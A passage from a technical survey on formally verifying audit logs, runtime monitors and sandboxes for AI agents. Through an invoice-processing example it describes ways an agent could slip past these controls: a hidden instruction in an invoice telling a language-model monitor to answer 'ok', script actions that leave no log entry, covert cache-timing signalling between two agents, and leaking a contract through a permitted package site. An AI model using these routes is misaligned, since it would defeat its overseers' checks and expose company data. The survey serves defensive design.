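The server would detect the change only when it received the whole log and checked every tag. According to Ma and Tsudik, Schneier and Kelsey had claimed that checking the last tag was as good as checking all of them. Anyone verifying the scheme in a proof assistant would have had to state that claim as a lemma, and the proof would have failed.

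An attacker can also delete entries from the end of the log, even when the keys change. Ma and Tsudik prevent this by combining all the tags into one and erasing the separate ones. In the chain above, this amounts to storing only the newest tag. An attacker who breaks in after entry 3 then finds tag_3 and k_4, but needs tag_2 to pass off the first two entries as the complete log. The defence fails if the attacker copied tag_2 earlier, perhaps from a backup. With only one tag, a failed check also doesn't show which entry is wrong.

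### Outside witnesses

A simpler remedy for missing entries is for the writer to send the newest tag and the number of entries to a witness on another machine after each entry. Even an attacker who has k can't change the reported entries unnoticed, because they would have to find different entries that produce the same tag.

| Attempt after a break-in that follows entry 3 | One fixed key | Changing keys, all tags kept | Changing keys, newest tag only | Witness has tag_3 |
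|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change entry 2 | succeeds | detected | detected | detected |
| Remove entry 3 | succeeds | succeeds | detected | detected |
| Add a false entry 4 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Cryptography on the machine alone cannot solve the problem in the last row. Ma and Tsudik write that nothing can protect log entries made after a break-in unless a remote server or trusted hardware helps renew the keys.

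A witness can be a very small program. *PoWER Never Corrupts* (LeBlanc, Lorch and colleagues, 2025) describes CapybaraNS, a verified notary service that stores only a counter and the last hash. One operation raises the counter and replaces the hash, and another signs the pair. The program has 278 lines of executable code and 673 lines of specification and proof. Once the specification existed, implementing and verifying the program took about nine hours. The signing code is unproved and belongs to the trusted base.

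A Merkle tree lets auditors check a single entry in a log of millions without downloading the rest. The log hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. To show that entry 2 is in a log of four, the log supplies the hash of entry 1 and the joint hash of entries 3 and 4, and the auditor recomputes the root. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the technique to the actions of AI agents, cites an earlier result that 3 KB of proof is enough for a log of 80 million events. A similarly short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

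*SoK* (2023), a survey of such logs, treats append-only growth and showing everyone the same log as separate properties. A dishonest company could keep two append-only logs and show one to its auditor and the other to a regulator. The auditor and regulator wouldn't notice until they compared the logs' roots. The specification therefore has to describe what several parties see, which a theorem about one program's memory can't do.

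Proofs about these systems are still incomplete. Even though Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates, has a machine-checked proof, *Automatic verification of transparency protocols* (2023) points out that the proof models the log as a trusted database. But the system is designed so that nobody has to trust the log. A newer internet standard applies the same idea to users' encryption keys. Linker's *Key Transparency Verification Update* (March 2026) reports a proof that covers a simplified search in which all users see the same version of the log.

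Several machines can also keep copies of a log and vote on the next entry. *A Formally Verified Protocol for Log Replication with Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) proves such a protocol secure in Isabelle, with about 300 lines for the model and 1,000 for the proofs. The work exposed two flaws that a pen-and-paper proof had missed. One let an attacker stop the machines from creating a valid log by reusing a signature from one vote in another vote running at the same time. The theorem does not cover the code that implements the protocol.

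### The specification of a log writer

Let log(L) mean that the storage holds the list of entries L and that only the log writer may change it. The basic specification of the function that adds an entry is:

{buf ↦ e * log(L)} append(buf) {buf ↦ e * log(L ++ [e])}

Here ++ joins two lists. The append function must own the buffer at buf while it runs. Otherwise another thread could change the entry after append computes the tag but before it writes the text, and the log would look tampered with.

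The triple shows that append keeps all the old entries, but another function might delete some. For the log to be append-only, every function in the interface that starts with log(L) must end with log(L'), where L is a prefix of L'.

A Hoare triple describes the state before and after a call, so it doesn't cover a crash partway through, such as a power failure. One solution is to add a crash condition, a statement that holds whenever a crash interrupts the call. For append, the crash condition would be that the recovery program, which runs after a restart, finds either L or L ++ [e].

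Code can easily violate this condition. Suppose the log keeps its length in an 8-byte number at the start, and the storage device writes 8 bytes at a time in any order. Adding a 16-byte entry then takes three writes, and a crash can leave any combination of them on the device, giving eight possible states. Four of these states contain the new length, but three of those four are missing at least half of the entry. In those three states, recovery would read garbage as the last entry.

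The remedy is a flush, a command that waits until all earlier writes are safely stored:

1. Write the entry and its tag beyond the current end of the log, and flush. Whatever a crash leaves there, recovery finds L, because the old length stops before it.
2. Write the new length and flush. This is a single 8-byte piece, so recovery finds either L or L ++ [e].

LeBlanc and colleagues handle crashes with an ordinary precondition. Before each write, the programmer must prove that every state a crash could leave behind is permitted. Most verification tools can check preconditions, whereas crash conditions need special support. For a write beyond the end of the log, the programmer only has to prove that recovery never reads those addresses, so the proof doesn't depend on which bytes are written.

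An auditor can't tell whether a missing last entry was lost in a crash or removed by an attacker. The company can tell the two apart if append finishes its last flush before the writer informs the witness, because a power failure alone then can't leave the log shorter than the witness's count.

The basic specification is false when threads write to the log concurrently. If two threads append at the same time, neither can guarantee that the log ends up as L ++ [e], since the other may add an entry first or immediately afterwards. The usual solution is a logically atomic specification, in which the log changes from its current contents, M, to M ++ [e] at one moment during the call. This guarantees to the caller that e is in the log afterwards, but not which entries surround it.

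### Verified storage code

*GoJournal* (Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2021) proves a specification of this kind for a journal that handles both crashes and concurrency. A journal groups several writes so that a crash leaves either all of them or none. The proof of a program built on GoJournal can then be much simpler, because it doesn't have to cover crashes or other threads. GoJournal's own proof uses Perennial, an extension of Iris for crashes. In the original version of Perennial, which Chajed and colleagues tested on a mail server, a translator turns Go code into a Rocq model, so the translator has to be correct too.

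CapybaraKV, the larger of the two systems by LeBlanc and colleagues, is a database designed for Microsoft's cloud storage. They wrote it in Rust and proved it correct with Verus, a tool that relies on an automatic solver.

| Lines of code | Trusted | Specification and proof | Executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapybaraKV's journal | 0 | 2,234 | 611 |
| CapybaraKV in total | 5,244 | 14,255 | 5,531 |
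| CapybaraNS | 414 | 673 | 278 |

CapybaraKV took a team of experts and newcomers about a year and a half to build. Verus checks it in 54 seconds, and it is faster than comparable unverified databases on many benchmarks. Of these components, its journal is the most similar to a log writer, but it clears its entries after use, which an audit log must never do.

The trusted code is almost as long as the executable code. It includes the description of how the storage hardware behaves, and Verus and the Rust compiler must also be correct. Midway through the project, a new version of the compiler changed how it lays out 128-bit numbers in memory. A compile-time check caught the change, which would otherwise have left the proofs relying on a false assumption.

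The method also can't handle a write that overlaps with another read or write in the same storage region. CapybaraKV therefore uses locks, or divides its data into regions with one writer each. The agent runtime could likewise keep one log per thread, but the auditor would then have to reconstruct the order of events across the logs.

CapybaraKV uses unkeyed checksums to detect faulty storage. An attacker who changes an entry can compute a new checksum, so an audit log still needs its HMAC tags. Even for accidental corruption, the theorem guarantees detection only up to a fixed number of wrong bits, which is one for data of any length.

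### A monitor with a proof

A complete log is of little use if nobody notices the bad entry in it, so a monitor checks the entries against rules. Suppose the company requires that someone has approved an invoice within the 24 hours before its payment, and that nobody has changed the bank details since. In temporal logic, the rule is:

pay(x) → (¬change(x)) S_[0,24] approve(x)

S is the "since" operator, which LeanGuard's rules also use. The formula α S_[a,b] β is true at position i of the log if there is a position j, no later than i, such that:

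- β is true at j,
- the time from j to i is at least a and at most b, and
- α is true at every position after j, up to and including i.

Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, present VeriMon+, a monitor for such formulas with a correctness proof in Isabelle. To evaluate "since", the basic algorithm keeps a table for each recent time with the values that still qualify. When new events arrive, it takes three steps:

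1. It drops the tables that are now too old.
2. It removes the values for which α is false, which here are the invoices with changed bank details.
3. It adds the new values for which β is true, which here are the new approvals.

All the values left in tables within the time window satisfy the formula. With four batches of events, the monitor does the following:

| Hour | Events | Invoices with a valid approval | Violations reported |
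|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve(A), approve(B) | A, B | none |
| 5 | change(B) | A | none |
| 9 | pay(A), pay(B) | A | B |
| 30 | pay(A) | none | A |

The optimised version avoids recomputing the union of the tables every time, and Basin and colleagues proved that it gives the same results.

Their theorem establishes that the monitor is sound and complete. Soundness means that whenever the monitor reports a position and a value, the formula is true there, however the log continues. Completeness means that if the events so far guarantee that the formula is true at some position, the monitor will eventually report it. To find violations, the company gives the monitor the negation of its rule.

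Formulas can also refer to the future, for example by requiring a receipt within an hour of each payment. The theorem's guarantee of an eventual report assumes that time always advances, but the monitor gets the time only from the events it receives. If the agent's last act is a payment and no more events arrive, the monitor never reports the missing receipt. A clock that sends an event every minute would fix this, as long as the agent can't stop the clock.

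The theorem also holds for a formula that doesn't quite match what the company intended. If an approval and a change of bank details share a batch of events, the approval counts as valid, because α has to be true only after position j. An attacker who can get both into one batch can have the money sent to a new account.

The formal development has about 15,000 lines of Isabelle, from which Isabelle generates 7,500 lines of OCaml. 170 lines of unverified code connect the generated code to a parser from MonPoly, an older, unverified monitor. A mistake in the parser could make the verified monitor check the wrong rule or misread a log entry.

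Basin and colleagues also compared VeriMon+ with unverified monitors on random inputs and found previously unknown bugs in MonPoly. VeriMon+ is faster than other monitors on some formulas and slower on others. With 1,000 events at each of 60 time stamps, it took 2.5 seconds to check a formula that combines three kinds of event, and MonPoly took 38. On a formula about alternating events, VeriMon+ took 34 seconds and Hydra, a specialised monitor, took 0.3.

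A company can run a fast unverified monitor and have a verified program check its verdicts. Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues verified such a checker in Isabelle (*A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, 2024). Their monitor, WhyMon, outputs a justification with each verdict, and the checker verifies that the justification is valid. Even if the monitor has bugs, the checker will not accept a false verdict.

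VeriMon+ reports a forbidden payment after it has happened, whereas LeanGuard evaluates its temporal rules before a call runs. Monitors are most useful for rules about the future, patterns that appear only over many calls, and harm that a person can still reverse.

### When the monitor is a language model

No temporal formula can express that an email is meant to deceive the supplier. Companies use language models to judge such things, and no proof covers those judgements because there is no formal definition of a deceptive email.

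*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) moves part of the judgement into logic. A language model breaks the user's instructions into small factual questions. Ordinary code answers the ones it can read directly from the agent's records, and the model answers the rest. An automatic solver then checks whether the answers satisfy the rules. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel booking that starts on the day of arrival. The flight costs $450 and arrives on 16 March, while the hotel costs $300 and the booking starts on 15 March. The solver finds that the $750 total is within the budget but that the dates break the rule.

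The proof covers only this last step. If the model misread the arrival date as 15 March, the solver would prove the trip acceptable. The rules can also be wrong. The example's formula requires the hotel booking to start on or after the day of arrival, so one that starts four days late would pass, although the user asked for the same day.

Zhou and colleagues report that the method improves accuracy by an average of 16.6% over language models that judge the whole record at once. The gain may be real, since models often struggle to keep track of several conditions together. But accuracy in these tests means agreement with the majority vote of three language models, one of which also served as the judge in the main experiment.

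The ordinary code around a model-based monitor is a better target for proof. Three theorems are within reach:

- **Delivery.** The model receives exactly the log entries it is supposed to judge, in order. If a long log doesn't fit into the model's input, the specification has to state which entries the code leaves out.
- **Recording.** The code appends the model's answer to the log unchanged, before anything acts on it.
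- **Enforcement.** The agent can't continue without the monitor's consent.

Let w be the number of calls by which the agent may run ahead of the monitor. Enforcement then means:

call i runs ⇒ for every call j ≤ i − w, the log contains the verdict "ok".

With w = 1, each call waits for the verdict on the previous one. A larger w makes the agent faster but allows up to w harmful calls before a stop takes effect. Any response other than "ok" stops the agent. If the monitor hangs, the agent stops after at most w further calls.

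These theorems hold even if the model is wrong every time. An invoice might contain a hidden instruction for the monitor to answer "ok". The delivery code passes the instruction to the model unchanged, the model answers "ok", the log records that verdict, and the agent continues.

### Actions that leave no entry

A proof about a log does not show that everything was logged, and tags, witnesses and Merkle trees protect only entries that already exist. A theorem about append covers only the entries that other code passes to it, so it still holds if that code passes only half of what the agent did.

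A proof about the agent runtime can close part of this gap for tool calls by showing that no call runs unless its entry is already in durable storage. LeanGuard follows this order, recording an attempt before running the tool. But the entry for a shell command might contain only `python tidy.py`. The log doesn't show which files the script read or whether it opened a network connection, and if the script emails a contract through the mail program in the sandbox, the mail tool's log stays empty. The auditor can still recompute every tag, the witness's count will match, and the monitor will have judged every entry correctly, even though no entry records the email.

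## Sandboxes and hypervisors

A sandbox must contain every program the agent might write inside it, whereas a permission check decides whether to allow one call at a time. The sandbox's specification therefore has to state what no program can do, which is harder than specifying the result of a function.

### Comparing two runs

Suppose the invoice company runs the agent's shell in one virtual machine and payroll software in another on the same server. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor divides the server's processor and memory among these machines. The company wants the agent to learn nothing about salaries.

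Data can leak between the two machines even if no page of memory ever belongs to both at once. Separation logic can express that specification with a star between the two machines' memory. But if the payroll machine shuts down and the hypervisor gives one of its pages to the agent's machine without erasing it, the agent can read the salaries, although the machines never shared a page. The company could add a rule about erasing pages, but data can also leak through leftover register values, error codes, or the order in which the hypervisor hands out memory, and nobody would know when the list of rules was complete.

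Noninterference covers all of these leaks with one condition. If two runs of the server differ only in the payroll data, the agent's machine must not be able to observe any difference between them, whatever the agent does on it. The agent then can't learn anything about the data.

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates a violation with two tiny machines, A and B. Each has a public register, which an observer can read, and a private one. Both run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register contains 1. With numbers filled in, the result is:

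| Machine | Private | Public before | Public after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The observer couldn't tell the machines apart before the program ran and can do so afterwards, so the program has leaked the private value.

A Hoare triple describes one run at a time, and no condition on single runs captures noninterference exactly. For example, the program Zero always writes 0 to the public register, One always writes 1, and Copy writes the private bit. Only Copy leaks the private bit. Yet every run of Copy is also a run of Zero or One, because Copy behaves like Zero when the private bit is 0 and like One when it is 1. Any condition on single runs that accepts all runs of Zero and One must therefore accept Copy too.

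Separation logic does help when a routine doesn't need the secret. A routine that runs safely without owning the memory cell that holds the secret can't read that cell, so its result can't depend on the secret. But a hypervisor saves and restores the registers of every virtual machine and erases their memory. It has to own all of their data, so the proof has to show that it never mixes one machine's data with another's.

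### Functional correctness first

Verification teams usually reach noninterference in three stages:

1. They prove functional correctness, so that each operation of the real code does exactly what its specification states.
2. They describe the system as a simple abstract machine, in which each request to the hypervisor is a single step, and prove that the code behaves like this machine. Such a proof is called a refinement.
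3. They prove noninterference for the abstract machine, where they no longer have to deal with pointers or loops.

Write s ~ t if the states s and t look the same to the observer. The main lemma in the third stage is

s ~ t ⇒ step(s) ~ step(t).

By induction, two states that look the same at the start still look the same after any number of steps.

The first stage makes the third manageable because, once a specification gives the result as a function of the starting state, comparing two runs only requires comparing two values of that function. For Copy, the function returns the private bit, so the lemma fails immediately.

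Code can refine its specification and still leak a secret, though. Suppose the specification of memory allocation lets the hypervisor return any free page. The code could then reveal a secret bit by returning an even-numbered page when the bit is 0 and an odd-numbered one when it is 1. The specification must therefore determine everything the observer can see, or the proof must show that the remaining choices don't depend on secrets.

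Real systems also release some information on purpose. If a virtual machine asks for another of its processors to be switched on, the hypervisor has to learn which one. A common solution is to compare only pairs of states that release the same information:

s ~ t and released(s) = released(t) ⇒ step(s) ~ step(t)

PerMIT's theorem about its confirmation gate has the same form, with the gate's record as the released information.

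### The Nitro Isolation Engine

The strongest proof of this kind in commercial use is for the Nitro Isolation Engine in Amazon's cloud. The engine separates virtual machines on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, which became generally available in June 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). The engine is always on for customers who use these servers.

Amazon's existing hypervisor also contains device drivers and business logic, and its developers hadn't designed it for verification. So Amazon's engineers moved the code that isolates guests (customers' virtual machines) into a small separate component, the isolation engine, and removed the privileges of the remaining hypervisor code. The hypervisor still controls which guests are created and when each one runs, but it must send a request to the engine for any operation that touches a guest, and the engine checks every request. The engine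 is a reference monitor of the kind described in the 1972 Anderson report.

The engine isolates guests mainly through a second layer of address translation. A guest's operating system uses what look like physical memory addresses, and a set of tables converts them into real ones. The agent's page 7 might be real page 1,207, while the payroll machine's page 7 is real page 5,311. These tables determine which memory a guest can reach, and Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, says that controlling them is the engine's primary job.

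The engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of Rust without advanced features such as dynamic dispatch, in which the program chooses at run time which version of a function to call. They defined the meaning of μRust programs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and wrote the specifications in separation logic. Unlike those in Verifiable C, these specifications require total correctness, which includes termination.

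One of the operations lets a guest switch on a virtual processor. If a virtual processor tries to switch itself on, the request makes no sense, because the processor must already be running to make it. In outline, the specification for this case is:

{caller is on * rest} cpu_on(caller) {result = AlreadyOn * caller is on * rest}

The real specification is much longer. It includes a detailed model of the machine and all the error checks that the code has already passed by this point.

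Verifiable C's tactics work forward through the code, but the Nitro proofs work backward from the desired result. The weakest precondition wp(c, Q) is the least restrictive condition under which the program c finishes safely in a state that satisfies Q. To prove {P} c {Q}, it is enough to show that P implies wp(c, Q). For example, the addition x + y of two unsigned 64-bit numbers is safe exactly when the sum is below 2^64, which holds if the routine's precondition guarantees that x and y are both below 2^63.

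Graviton5 has 192 cores, so several may call the engine at the same time. Mulligan reports that the team used Iris and Verus to verify the locks and barriers that coordinate the cores. In a ticket lock, for instance, each core takes a number and waits its turn. The main proof uses a different tool, Isabelle. Unless someone has formally connected the proofs, people have to check that the locks' proved behaviour matches what the Isabelle proof assumes.

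Chong, Dockins and colleagues list three classes of property that the proofs establish:

- **Functional correctness.** Each covered operation does what its specification states. It also terminates and causes no memory errors or other run-time errors.
- **Confidentiality.** A guest's state stays hidden from a broadly defined observer, apart from information that the specification allows to leave.
- **Integrity.** Operations on one guest don't affect another guest's private state.

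Proving confidentiality requires comparing pairs of runs, while proving integrity requires only comparing the payroll machine's private state before and after each operation on the agent's machine, within a single run.

The models and proofs had about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and have about 330,000 now. Many lines specify the processor, the code and the security properties rather than prove anything. Isabelle could check the December 2025 version in half an hour on an ordinary laptop, according to the University of Washington's *Isabelle/HOL*. Amazon's accounts call the engine small and minimal but don't give its size, so nobody can compare its ratio of proof to code with that of other projects.

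### What the Nitro proofs leave out

The theorems about Amazon's Nitro hypervisor cover only part of its isolation engine, which is one part of the hypervisor, though Amazon calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Mulligan referred to correctness for all operations in the December 2025 announcement. Chong and colleagues give a narrower list for 2026: the core requests for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility requests, and some of the code that handles faults, such as a guest's attempt to use an address that isn't available to it. The proofs don't yet cover the code that manages PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller.

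The gap around devices is significant because a network card can read and write memory directly, without going through the processor's translation tables. If the unproved code gave a card access to the wrong pages, the card could expose memory that the proved code had protected correctly. The argument about unverified neighbours therefore also applies inside the engine.

The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, as Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. Researchers recently found problems in that compiler. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, published by the AI company Anthropic in December 2026, tested several ways of using language models to find violations of a program's implicit rules. In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude tried to prove that safe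 Rust code can't misuse memory and found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after Rust has freed it. The compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years.

This bug is probably less of a threat to the verified operations than to the rest of the engine, which relies on the compiler to reject memory-unsafe programs. The verified operations have proofs of memory safety that don't depend on those checks. A compiler bug that turns correct Rust into wrong machine code could still break both.

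Saidi writes that Amazon plans to make the source code and proofs available to third parties. Until it does, outsiders have to take the specifications on trust as well.

For the invoice company, the engine provides a strong barrier between the agent's virtual machine and others on the same server, but none inside the agent's machine. If the permission check runs there too, the theorem covers the check and the shell only as parts of one guest, and it does not rule out the shell editing the policy. The company would have to put the check in a separate virtual machine.

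### seL4 and the verified KVM core

seL4 showed in 2009 that a proof of this size was possible. It is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the hardware. The first proof covered about 8,700 lines of C. Counts of its length range from 200,000 lines to the quarter of a million that University of Washington gives, and the proof has since grown much longer. At the lower figure, there were 23 lines of Isabelle for every line of C.

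People quote both 11 and 20 person-years for the proof effort, and both numbers come from the seL4 team's 2009 paper. The proof specific to seL4 took about 11 person-years, and another 9 went into tools, libraries and methods that later projects could reuse. The team estimated that verifying a similar kernel with those tools would take about 6 person-years.

The seL4 proof, like the Nitro proof, began with functional correctness and added isolation later. seL4 controls access with capabilities, which are tokens that let a program use a particular object, such as a page of memory. The noninterference theorem holds for a given policy if whoever sets up the system assigns capabilities that match it. If the company gives the agent and the payroll software a shared page, data can flow through that page without violating the theorem.

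The first proof assumed that the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The University of Washington reports that the developers have seen no bugs in the verified parts of the code, though they still test the unverified parts and the assumptions.

A new kernel is of little use to a company whose software needs Linux. SeKVM, from Columbia University, builds on KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor. Its developers moved the code that protects virtual machines into a core of about 3,800 lines and treated the rest of KVM and Linux as untrusted. They proved in Rocq that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of the virtual machines' data, which took about two person-years. To avoid the trap in refinement described above, they designed the layers of the proof so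 that higher layers can't hide leaks that occur in lower ones.

Columbia Engineering (2021) called SeKVM the first formally verified system for cloud computing, five years before Amazon made a similar claim about Nitro. The claims are compatible if Amazon's is about commercial use. Mulligan names SeKVM and seL4 among the projects that inspired Nitro, which shares SeKVM's basic design of a small proved core beneath a large hypervisor that no longer has to be trusted with customers' data.

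### Containers and system-call filters

Agents often run in containers, which are lighter than virtual machines. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but all the containers on a machine use the same Linux kernel. Proving that containers are isolated would therefore require a proof about Linux, which nobody has. Edera, which sells an alternative based on the Xen hypervisor, counted 18.3 million lines of code in Linux and 79,161 in Xen. Edera calls this count naive, and much of Linux consists of drivers that any particular server never loads, but the full Linux count is about 2,100 times the length of the C code in seL4's first proof.

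A system-call filter reduces how much of the kernel an agent can reach. Programs open files, start processes and send data by making system calls to the kernel. Linux has several hundred of these calls. The filter checks each call's number and arguments, then allows or blocks it. For the invoice agent, the filter might allow calls that read and write open files and block those that create network connections.

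The decision is simple enough to verify, and Jitk, a 2014 system that translates filters into machine code, has a correctness proof in Rocq. But a Linux filter receives only the raw numbers in the call. When a program opens a file, the argument is a pointer to the file's name, and the filter can't follow pointers. It can block all attempts to open files by name, but it can't allow `invoices/118.pdf` while blocking `contracts/7.pdf`. Other code in the kernel has to make that distinction. A bug in the kernel code that handles any allowed call can also let the agent escape the sandbox, even if the filter is correct.

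Linux lets programs load small pieces of code, called eBPF programs, into the kernel to inspect network traffic or measure performance. The eBPF verifier first checks each one and rejects it if it might misuse memory. Despite its name, the verifier is ordinary kernel code without a full correctness proof, and Faisal reports that Anthropic's project found more than 100 flaws in it. These flaws don't directly affect system-call filters, because the filters use an older and simpler language. A company can also use a filter to block the system call that loads eBPF programs.

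Some researchers are trying to replace parts of the kernel with proved code. Asterinas is a kernel written in Rust that can run Linux programs. *KVerus* (2026) presents a tool that has a language model write proofs for such code and Verus check them. The tool verified 23 previously unproved functions in Asterinas's memory-management system, using 1,387 lines of proof code. In tests on whole code repositories, it succeeded on 51% of the tasks. This is useful progress on one part of a kernel, but still far from a proof of isolation for the whole kernel.

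### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a simple, low-level language that many companies use to run untrusted code. A WebAssembly program can read and write only its own block of memory and can affect the outside world only through functions that the host program supplies. If the invoice company supplies a function for reading invoices but none for using the network, the agent's code cannot make a network connection, provided the runtime is correct.

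Researchers have defined the language formally in Isabelle, found errors in its design while doing so, and proved that its type system is sound. Roughly, a program that passes the type check always has a defined next step unless it has finished or stopped with an error.

That theorem is about the language, but the processor runs machine code compiled from it. Suppose a WebAssembly instruction computes an address by adding a fixed offset to an index. Both are 32-bit numbers, so the sum is always below 2^33. Some runtimes reserve enough address space for every such sum and let the processor catch accesses to the unused part. Programs then run faster because they don't need a check on each access.

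In 2023, Wasmtime's developers fixed a bug in this calculation in their widely used runtime. On some processors, its compiler could produce 35-bit addresses, so a program could reach memory up to about 34 GB from the start of its block, possibly including another program's data. The bug did not affect the soundness theorem, because the faulty code was in the compiler.

vWasm, a research compiler from Carnegie Mellon University, has a machine-checked proof against this kind of failure. The theorem establishes that the compiled code stays inside its sandbox, not that it computes the right answer. This makes the proof easier and is enough for isolation, since a wrong calculation inside the sandbox harms only the program that made it. The functions that the host supplies still need their own proofs. If the function for reading invoices accepts `../contracts/7.pdf` as a file name, the agent can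 read a contract from a perfectly isolated sandbox.

### Python interpreters

Agents write a lot of Python, and almost all Python code runs on CPython, an interpreter written mostly in C. CPython's developers didn't design it to confine hostile programs. By default, it lets programs open files and start processes. Removing those functions wouldn't be enough, because an agent that can corrupt the interpreter's memory may still be able to call them. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how AI agents translated CPython functions into Lean and proved theorems about the translations. The work produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

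The project has so far covered 16% of CPython and 10% of the interpreter's core, in 613,318 lines of Lean. The proofs are about Lean copies of the C code. Tests compare each copied function with the C original on tens of thousands of inputs, much as Amazon's random tests compare Cedar's Lean model with the Rust engine. The 16% also leaves out memory bookkeeping code, which a proof of isolation would have to include.

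Anthropic took the opposite approach and built a smaller interpreter from scratch. Its model Claude wrote the interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, as part of a project that also produced proofs for 123 existing libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Verus proof shows that the interpreter follows CPython's semantics, the rules for what each program does.

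Andrews and Zhang point out that Python has no complete, precise definition, and that in practice the language is whatever CPython does. Somebody therefore had to write the formal rules for the proof, and those rules could be wrong. To check them, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs and differed for roughly 850, which OpenNET reports were known edge cases.

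The proof shows that the Rust code follows the formal rules, and the random programs test whether those rules match CPython. If the proof is right, a result that differs from CPython's usually means that the rules are wrong, not the Rust code. Random programs may miss the strange cases that an attacker would look for.

For a sandbox, what a program can reach matters more than whether the interpreter agrees with CPython. An interpreter that rounds a number differently may give the agent an unexpected result, but it doesn't let the agent escape. The invoice company needs a guarantee that no program can do anything outside the interpreter except call the functions the company supplies. A proof that the interpreter follows its rules comes close to this if the rules give programs no other way to act outside the interpreter.

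Such an interpreter would also help with commands such as `python tidy.py`, which LeanGuard had to refuse. In a small interpreter, the script could move a file only by calling a function such as `move_invoice`. The company could send each of those calls through the permission check and the log, so the check wouldn't have to predict what the whole script does. However, scripts could use only the supported subset, which may exclude the libraries that agents rely on for spreadsheets or PDF files.

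Even if the code is memory-safe and the interpreter is correct, the operating system must still be trusted. OpenNET also lists threads, dynamic linking (loading libraries while a program runs) and abnormal hardware behaviour as risks that Anthropic's proofs do not cover.

### Timing channels

The proofs for Nitro and seL4 use models without a clock, so two runs count as the same if they give the observer the same values, even at different speeds. An attacker can measure the difference in speed. The agent's machine could fill a shared cache (a small, fast memory near the processor) with its own data, wait, and then time reading the data again. Slow reads mean that another machine has pushed some of the data out, which reveals something about the memory that machine used.

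Two cooperating agents could also use the cache to communicate on purpose. One keeps the cache busy to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0, and the other reads each bit by measuring its own speed. If each is in its own virtual machine, neither touches the other's memory, and no message appears in the log.

Proving guarantees about timing requires support from the hardware as well as a clock in the model. Lau (2026), in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, explains that the usual contract between hardware and software specifies what each instruction computes but not how long it takes, so a proof about software can't derive a timing guarantee from it. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024), in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, argued that the isolation in ordinary processors and operating systems is too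 weak to protect secrets from malicious code on the same machine. They specified and verified hardware support for enclaves, which are protected areas that don't leak through timing.

Amazon instead avoids sharing some of the hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a design in which customers' machines never share the two levels of cache closest to the processor cores, which rules out attacks that depend on sharing those caches. This design rule is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the Nitro theorems, and it doesn't automatically cover every other resource that machines on one server might share.

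### Devices, settings and permitted connections

Nitro moves storage and networking onto dedicated hardware, so a guest's data also passes through devices that the isolation engine's proofs don't describe. These devices run their own firmware, and a fault in it could send data to the wrong machine or change it on the way to disk. seL4's proofs also assume that devices can't write to arbitrary memory. Hardware can restrict which pages each device may access, but the proofs then depend on both that hardware and the code that configures it being correct.

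Mistakes in settings are more mundane and probably easier to make. BoxLite, for example, is a sandbox that combines a small virtual machine with restrictions on the process around it. The Rust version applies all of these restrictions if a program passes no security options, but the Python version turns them all off if a program passes an empty set of options, `SecurityOptions()`. A programmer could easily assume the two are equivalent. The documentation warns about this and recommends choosing a named level of protection explicitly.

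The same sandbox software can also provide very different protection on different machines. Coproduct documents a setup in which all sandboxes run inside one virtual machine, share its kernel and network, and ignore the network policy. According to the documentation, this mode is unsuitable for untrusted code. A company might test its policy in the stronger mode and then deploy the weaker one, where the same policy file has no effect on the network.

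Even with the right settings, an isolation theorem doesn't rule out anything the company has permitted. Suppose the agent needs to install software packages, and the company lets the agent's machine connect to one public package site. The agent can leak a supplier's contract by publishing it there in a package. Confidentiality in Nitro means that data leaves a guest only in permitted ways, and this connection is one of them. Allowing only downloads wouldn't prevent the leak, because the agent chooses the web address it requests and can include the contract's text in it.

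## What the proofs cost and where the cost stops scaling

Amazon could justify writing 330,000 lines of Isabelle for a component that protects every customer on its servers, but the invoice company has only one permission check and a few programmers. Tweag (2026) observes that all formal methods have a cost, and that most software teams used to conclude, rightly or wrongly, that they would never recover it. AI systems that write proofs have changed this calculation, but they reduce the cost of some parts of the work much more than others.

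### Where the work goes

Somebody first has to write the specification, which is between a fifth and three-fifths as long as the code in four well-known verified kernels and hypervisors. At that ratio, a permission service with 2,000 lines of code might need 400 to 1,200 lines of specification, and people should read all of them closely.

Someone must also write the invariants, which O'Connor and Poelstra found to be the hard part of their proof. Automatic solvers don't remove this work. The programming language Dafny passes its proof goals to a solver, but Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that programmers often still have to supply loop invariants, intermediate assertions and reasons why a loop terminates. Few software developers have learned the logic this requires.

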